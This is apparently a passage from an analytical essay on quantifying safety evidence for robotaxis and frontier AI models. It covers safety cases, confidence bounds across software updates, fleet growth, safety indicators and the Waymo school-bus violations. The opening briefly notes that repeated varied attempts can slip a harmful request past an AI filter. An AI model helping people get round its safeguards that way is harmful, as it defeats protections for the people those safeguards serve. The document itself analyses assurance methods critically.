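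A general-purpose AI model has no fixed operational design domain, because it may draft a letter one minute and write software the next. It also has no natural unit of exposure. A developer could count harmful outcomes per conversation, per task or per hour of an agent's work, and could make the rate look lower by choosing a smaller unit. Misuse makes any average even less informative, because people deliberately search for a model's failures, which drivers don't normally do with robotaxis. If a filter lets through one harmful request in 10,000, someone who tries 10,000 independent variations has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, and can then reuse the wording that worked.

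The structure of a safety case carries over to frontier AI better than the statistics do. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It uses an "inability" argument, in which the developer tries to show that the model would not make conventional attackers more effective and could not enable new kinds of attack. Once a model has these abilities, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards control it or that it can be trusted not to cause the harm.

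Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence for a fragment of the argument with only seven components. They found that 95 percent confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3 percent in each component, which they thought very hard to achieve for judgements about future events. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat one of their examples, the claim that a developer would take a dangerous function out of service within a week. The developer has to detect a new kind of attack within a day (estimated at 48 percent), revise the safety case within five days (81 percent) and take the system offline within one more (56 percent). Each step relies on the one before it, so multiplying the estimates is correct here and gives 22 percent. Even if the estimates are rough, a figure that low shows that the plan needs work and that detection is the weakest step.

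For estimates like these, Barrett and colleagues propose using a panel of language models as the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting opinions, because others can reproduce the method. But as Graydon and Holloway note, a technique that always gives a rating of "medium" is also perfectly repeatable. Models trained on much the same text may well make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Barrett and colleagues also advise bringing in outsiders to look for flaws in the safety case, which seems more useful and doesn't require probabilities.

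Lee and colleagues propose standard parts from which developers can assemble a safety case. They reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence into types. One type of claim holds only within stated limits, for example that a system is safe when authorised employees use it on internal text documents. This gives a general-purpose model something like a design domain, at least for one use. They also describe patterns for four common problems: hazards that appear only during testing, the lack of a correct answer to compare with, frequent updates, and numerical thresholds. Comparisons in the reviewed studies often relied on a baseline that nobody had shown to be safe, and at most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release.

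### Testing the statistical step

Lee and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a government system for evaluating tenders, the bids that companies submit for public contracts. Two people normally score each bid independently, but in the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaces one of them. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the claim is only that a person and the model together are at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people.

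This example avoids the hardest problems because the model is general-purpose but its use is narrow, and a tender is a good unit of exposure.

On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent in 3.0 percent of cases, and pairs that included GPT-4o in 2.8 percent. Lee and colleagues set a limit of 5 percent, state with 95 percent confidence that the result is below it, and conclude that the government can safely adopt the system. They don't publish the counts behind the percentages. If each tender is either consistent or not, the count must be a whole number, but 2.8 percent of 200 is 5.6. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true rate is 5.2 percent for five inconsistent tenders and 5.8 percent for six, both above the limit. If the percentages are instead averages of some finer score, nobody can check the claim without knowing how much the scores varied.

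Lee and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the 5 percent limit applies to. They first define the tested quantity as the difference between the two kinds of pair, which is −0.2 percentage points, but later use the rate of 2.8 percent instead. If the limit applies to the difference, the system passes, because the pairs with GPT-4o are at most about 2.6 points worse at 95 percent confidence, assuming the two sets of results are independent samples. But a margin of 5 points would let inconsistency rise from 3 to 8 percent, which few people would describe as no worse. The apparent improvement of 0.2 points is less than half a tender in 200, far too little to distinguish from chance.

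About 500 tenders would be enough to test the rate fairly. If the true rate is 2.8 percent, a sample of that size has roughly an 80 percent chance of showing that it is below 5 percent. But more tenders would not show that the scores are right, because a person and GPT-4o may agree on a bid only because the same confident but empty paragraph impressed them both.

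## Keeping the estimate valid when the system or its surroundings change

Suppose the example fleet gets new software every month, so that each version drives about 0.8 million miles. If a version has no serious-injury crashes in that month, the failure-free formula gives 95 percent confidence only that its rate is below 3.6 crashes per million miles, which is 36 times the claimed limit. A version with a rate ten times the claimed limit would still have a 43 percent chance of a month without such a crash.

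An assessor who starts again with every version will therefore never know much about any of them. Adding up the miles of all versions gives 30 million in three years, but almost all of those miles were driven before last month's update and could not have exposed a fault it introduced. The earlier miles should count for something, but less than miles driven by the current version. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) points out in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* that safety standards allow such "proven in use" evidence without specifying how much weight it should have.

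### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Zhao and colleagues extended their worst-case method to two unknown crash rates, one for the old version and one for the new. As before, the assessor states a confidence θ that the old version meets its goal ε. The assessor also states a confidence φ (phi) that the new version is no worse than the old one. After m crash-free miles with the old version and n with the new, the lowest possible confidence that the new version's rate is within the limit p is

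wG / [wG + (1 − θ)H + (1 − φ)K]

where w = θ + φ − 1, G = (1 − ε)ᵐ⁺ⁿ, H = (1 − p)ᵐ⁺ⁿ and K = (1 − p_l)ᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ. If θ and φ add up to 1 or less, the lowest confidence is zero.

The three terms represent the cases a pessimist would consider: both versions meet the goal (G), both are just over the limit (H), or the old version was as good as the floor p_l allows and the update pushed the new one just over the limit (K). Crash-free miles with the old version make the second case less likely but not the third, because a nearly perfect old version would have produced the same record.

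Suppose the example fleet's old version has driven 30 million miles without a crash, θ is 0.9 and the goal is one crash per 100 million miles. The new version then needs this much crash-free driving for 95 percent confidence:

| Confidence φ that the update did no harm | Crash-free miles with the new version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 5.6 million |
| 0.9 | 13 million |
| 0.8 | 22 million |

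At φ = 0.95, the new version would need almost seven months of driving, but the operator replaces it after one month. With monthly updates, the operator in practice needs about 97 percent confidence in each update before releasing it.

At φ = 0.9, the updated car needs more miles than a car with no earlier record, which needs only 8.3 million if θ is 0.9. Zhao and colleagues explain that this seemingly absurd result arises because the assessors start from different beliefs. The assessor of the car without a record has independent grounds for thinking that this version meets its goal. The assessor of the updated car has such grounds only for the old version and has to rely on φ for the new one. Zhao and colleagues advise comparing the results with and without the old evidence instead of discarding it.

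A longer crash-free record for the old version can even increase the amount of driving the new version needs. At φ = 0.99, the new version again needs some driving of its own once the old one has gone more than about 154 million miles without a crash. By then the old version appears nearly perfect, and the pessimist assigns all of the remaining 1 percent doubt to the possibility that the update made it less safe.

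Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, traced this effect to the meaning of φ. An assessor may know only that, in 90 percent of all pairs of an older and a newer system, the newer is at least as safe. The other 10 percent could be the very pairs in which the older system was excellent. If the assessor can justify the 90 percent figure whatever the old system's true failure rate is, which they call unconditional improvement, more good experience with the old system no longer reduces confidence in the new one. As the old system's record grows, the lowest confidence approaches the value given by the single-version formula with φ in place of θ.

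This removes the paradox, but the operator of the example fleet still gains little confidence from a month of driving. With φ = 0.9 and an unlimited crash-free record before it, a new version starts at 90 percent confidence and finishes its month at 90.7 percent, so the result depends almost entirely on the assessor's opinion of the latest update. Doubts about successive updates also add up. If each of twelve monthly updates independently has a 1 percent chance of making the car less safe, the chance that none of them does is 89 percent.

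The clearest case of unconditional improvement is adding an independent safety monitor to a system, because the new system then fails only in situations where the old one also failed. This reasoning works for a reactor, where an unnecessary shutdown is safe. It works less well for a car, because a monitor that brakes needlessly can cause rear-end crashes that the old car would not have had. It is even harder to show that retraining a neural network is an unconditional improvement, because the network may lose abilities it had before.

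Other work starts from the possibility that a design has no dangerous faults. As a simplified example, suppose long operation has made an assessor 80 percent confident that the old design is fault-free, and analysis of a small change gives 98 percent confidence that it added no fault. The probability that the new design is fault-free, and so will never fail however long it operates, is then at least 78 percent. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) combined this kind of belief with worst-case inference. It found that operation before a change can add substantially to confidence, mostly while there is little experience after it, and that the benefit depends on the strength of the analysis of the change. A simple emergency stop in a mine vehicle might be a plausible candidate for a fault-free design, unlike a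 city car's learned perception software.

### The same car in a new season or city

The two-variable method also covers a car that stays the same while its surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply it to a car that has driven in a city through winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult conditions make up 14 percent of its winter scenarios but 9 percent of its summer ones, which they take as grounds for 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. The claim they assess is modest, that the car fails less than once per 1,000 scenarios. The assessor starts with 80 percent confidence that the car's failure rate in each season is ten times lower than this limit.

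They report that, after 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 old failure-free winter scenarios raises the lowest confidence from 84.4 to 89.9 percent, and that the old scenarios replace about 120 new ones. Both percentages are too high for a worst case. Under the stated assumptions, the lowest confidence is 82.7 percent without the winter evidence and at most 84.7 percent with it, so the old scenarios replace at most about 160 new ones. Either way, it takes several old scenarios to replace one new one, and using the old ones takes little effort only because the operator already has them.

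The comparison of difficult conditions also depends on knowing which conditions are difficult for the car. Rain and darkness are less common in summer, but renovation work may well be more common, and the weather was not why the car hit the two fitters. An operator who lists only bad weather as difficult would be confident that summer is safer, even though more people may be carrying plasterboard across the road. When summer turns to winter, the comparison gives no support for the car's safety, because rain and darkness become more common.

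### Why falling take-over rates are not enough

Developers can also track the rate of take-overs in test driving across software versions. The rate usually falls as the software improves, but extrapolating the trend to the next version may be unreliable.

Zhao and colleagues object that a falling trend does not mean that every update is an improvement. Suppose take-overs halve with each version, from 64 per 100,000 miles to 2 after five updates. A curve fitted to these points predicts 1 for the next version. Even if that version mishandles a new layout of roadworks, the prediction will still be 1 on the day of release, because all the data come from earlier software. The forecast improves only after the failures have begun, but the public needs to know about the latest version before then.

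The count of take-overs also falls when drivers become less attentive. If a driver who used to notice 99 out of 100 dangerous moments now notices 90, recorded take-overs fall by about 9 percent even though the car hasn't changed. A developer who rewards a low count gives drivers a reason to wait longer before taking over. Even a real fall in software errors may not reduce crashes in proportion, because the remaining errors may be the ones a safety monitor or a human is least likely to catch.

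To base a safety claim on the trend, a developer would have to show that each update makes dangerous failures rarer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that restrictions on how a network learns, simulation, and a library of past failures to repeat before each release might help to show this, but they doubt that anyone can show it fully. A developer who could show it would then have an argument for φ, and the curve would add little.

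### Letting the fleet grow with its record

An operator can also make a more limited claim about safety. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how much further a fleet can drive before the chance of a crash exceeds, say, 10 percent, rather than whether its long-run crash rate is below a limit. The operator releases a few vehicles for a short time, and each crash-free period justifies more driving in the next.

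The assessor states one number, the probability P that the car is so safe that it will practically never cause a crash during the period in question. If it isn't, a pessimist assumes whatever failure rate would be worst. Let u be the chance that a car with that failure rate would have got through the driving so far. The chance of a crash during the next stretch, k times as long as the record, is then

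(1 − P)(u − uᵏ⁺¹) / [P + (1 − P)u]

For P = 0.8 and k = 3, the worst value of u is about 0.61, which gives about a 10 percent chance of a crash. The worst value is intermediate because a much more dangerous car would probably have crashed already, while a much safer one would probably get through the next stretch too. An operator who accepts a 10 percent risk may therefore drive another three times the distance already on record.

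Suppose the example fleet's 200 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year, and the operator starts with ten of them. In the first month they drive 42,000 miles without a crash. The fleet may then drive three times that distance, or 125,000 miles, which is enough for 30 cars in the second month. If that month is also crash-free, the record is 167,000 miles and the fleet may drive another 500,000, enough for 120 cars in the third month. After a crash-free third month, the record is 667,000 miles and the fleet may drive 2 million more, enough for all 200 cars for about ten weeks.

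By the usual formula, 667,000 crash-free miles show only that the rate is below 45 crashes per 10 million miles. The operator has reached full size by relying on P and a series of short-term promises, without direct proof of the original claim. The first month has no earlier record to support it, so its worst-case risk is the full 20 percent. Because the 10 percent limit applies to each step separately, the total risk over several steps can also approach 20 percent. A less confident operator must proceed much more slowly. If P is about 0.5, the next stretch can be only half as long as the record, so the first ten cars could not continue for a second full month.

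Bishop and colleagues also show that fleet growth shortens this margin in calendar time. With a constant fleet and k = 3, one safe year supports three more. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the same k supports only √(k + 1) − 1 = 1 more year, because the growing fleet accumulates miles faster. In an example with k = 5, the margin after five years of steady production is 7.2 years, and doubling production then cuts it to 5.8.

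They consider the method sound for small fleets that do a fixed job in a controlled place, such as trucks in a mine. They recommend it for cars on public roads only in the early period. Even if the example fleet meets its goal, it has about a 10 percent chance of a serious-injury crash in its first year at full size, and in this model a single crash reduces confidence to zero. The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Ten cars that spend June and July in the city centre haven't driven in snow or during the school run. If their software were updated in August, the operator would have only φ to connect the summer's record to the new version.

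### A safety case that changes with the data

Crash counts are slow to reveal that an assumption has become false. In a dynamic safety case, engineers connect the claims to measurements from operation, called safety performance indicators, and revise the argument when the measurements change. Each indicator needs a quantity, a threshold and an amount of exposure. The example fleet's safety case assumes that a tenth of its driving is at night, so a useful indicator would be that night driving makes up at most 12 percent of the total in any month. If the operator doubles the share of night driving, the indicator fails within the month, whereas the higher crash rate would take many years to show in the crash count.

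*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself along the centre line of a runway, with a neural network estimating its position from camera images. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. Engineers draw a diagram with the causes on the left, the accident on the right, and between them the barriers that should stop the causes from leading to the accident. One barrier switches off the camera-based estimate when it can no longer be trusted, for example because the markings are hard to see. Another is emergency braking.

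In 32 flight tests, the switch-off barrier worked 24 times, a reliability of 0.75. Denney and Pai set the indicator's threshold at two failures in ten taxi runs. The operator, wanting more aircraft to use the runway, then leaves the camera system on for longer before switching it off. No aircraft leaves the runway, but by the original requirement the barrier now fails in four of ten runs. Adding these runs to the flight tests lowers the reliability to 30/42, or 0.71. Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the markings are hidden, from 5 to 6.7 percent. The calculated chance of running off the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi runs, a factor of 1.49.

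The risk stays in the same official class, "low", so an inspector who checked only the class would see nothing wrong. If the operator then also delays emergency braking, the risk rises to about 15 times its approved level and leaves the class, still without an accident. Denney and Pai call this practical drift. Each relaxation seems harmless because no accident followed the last one. Their indicator reveals the drift at the first relaxation, before there are any runway accidents to count.

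They count the six other runs as successful switch-offs, which implies that the markings were hidden in those runs too, but they count hidden markings only four times. Depending on which count is right, the risk rose by a factor of roughly 1.7 or 2.1. The figure of 0.71 also mixes tests of the old barrier with runs of the relaxed one, which by itself worked in six runs out of ten. Even a barrier whose reliability was still exactly 0.75 would have an almost 50% chance of failing more than twice in ten runs. With so many false alarms, the people who are supposed to act on the indicator would soon stop paying attention to it. A longer exposure would reduce the false alarms but delay the warning.

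No indicator tracks a kind of danger that is missing from the diagram. Denney and Pai can update the probability that markings are hidden because their diagram includes hidden markings as a cause. If another vehicle strays onto the runway and the diagram doesn't include that cause, every indicator can stay within its threshold until the collision. Denney and Pai leave changes to the diagram itself for later work.

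### Estimates for each situation

An indicator that averages over all conditions can hide a failure in one of them. The *CUBICS* method (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) divides the design domain into situations such as "rain at night" and keeps a separate estimate for each. A component can run in the background, without controlling the car, while a program counts its successes and failures. If a failure occurs when the program puts the probability of rain at 80 percent, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one. The estimates are expressed as opinions in subjective logic, which also record how little evidence supports them.

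In a test on a public collection of driving images, their detector found 65 percent of the people overall:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The fog result has almost no effect on the overall figure because it comes from 22 people out of nearly 25,000. If the 22 are independent, the true detection rate in fog at dawn or dusk lies between about 8 and 45 percent. They may not be independent, since several people can appear in the same picture. A detection rate of 25 percent is not adequate, although Herd and colleagues put this situation among those where detection looks adequate but the data are scarce. Their advice to keep the car out of such fog or collect more data is still sensible.

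The number of situations soon outgrows the data. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 situations, and most would have few observations or none. The collection contained only one example of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method estimates a detection rate of one third for that situation, and would have estimated two thirds if the detector had found the truck. Herd and colleagues rightly treat such an estimate as a reason to run more tests. Like the simulated drive past traffic cones, this test relied on data for which the right answers were already known.

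CUBICS is meant to follow a system through its life, but it gives old evidence as much weight as new, so its estimates respond slowly when the system changes. Suppose a detector has found 9,000 of 10,000 people in some situation, and an update then reduces its true detection rate from 90 to 60 percent. After 1,000 more people, the estimate is still 87 percent, and it takes a total of 5,000 people after the update to bring it down to 80. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that the method cannot recognize situations nobody has defined. In the shopping street, it would have counted the fitters as two more misses in "clear, daytime", where they would barely change an estimate based on thousands of ordinary pedestrians.

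### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street in Atlanta beside such a bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and continued down its other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. It had no record of a crash or injury. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about 2 million a week, so the investigators thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

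In Austin, Texas, the school district counted at least 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year. On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the district that software updates had dealt with the problem. The district replied that five of the violations had happened after that letter, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for another software update. Waymo said a software fault had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on, according to the Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

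The next documented failure happened differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, a month after Waymo notified NHTSA of the recall. An empty robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and several human drivers went past. The robotaxi sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the extended stop arms, but nobody was hurt.

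Correcting the car's own decision to drive on would not necessarily prevent this, because the car acted on a wrong answer from a person. The investigators had not yet determined the probable cause. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more passing in Austin, on 25 March. Koopman had already concluded in January, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

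The nineteen illegal passings could not have appeared in Waymo's crash rates, which were far better than those of human drivers, because no robotaxi hit anyone. Even a few injuries would have been hard to notice in those rates. Suppose one illegal passing in 1,000 seriously injures a child. Nineteen passings would then add about 0.02 expected injuries. In fifteen weeks, Waymo's cars drove about 30 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about six serious-injury crashes. An analyst who watched only the overall rate could have waited decades for a child to be injured this way, and then attributed the injury to chance.

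Counting the illegal passings themselves gives an answer much faster. If the school year began in mid-August, the 14 violations before Waymo's letter amount to a little more than one a week. Five more followed in the rest of November, which is no sign of improvement. Given the earlier rate, about two and a half school weeks without a violation would have shown with 95 percent confidence that the update had reduced the problem. A safety performance indicator of this kind, measured while schools were open and buses were running, could have been a condition for calling the fault fixed.

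Waymo replied that there had been no collisions and that its cars safely passed through thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country (Carrier Management, 2026). We can't compare that national figure with 19 violations in one district without knowing how many encounters the cars had there. The raw count of violations also doesn't show whether human drivers do better. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of such violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers, who also drive far more miles there. The robotaxis may well have broken the law less often per encounter, but they all run the same software, so one fault can recur at every bus stop until someone fixes it.

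An indicator would have needed data that didn't depend on the car's understanding of the scene. In the January incident, the remote assistant had told the car that the school bus had no active signals, so a log based on the car's understanding could have recorded inactive signals and a lawful manoeuvre. The cameras on the bus recorded the stop arms.
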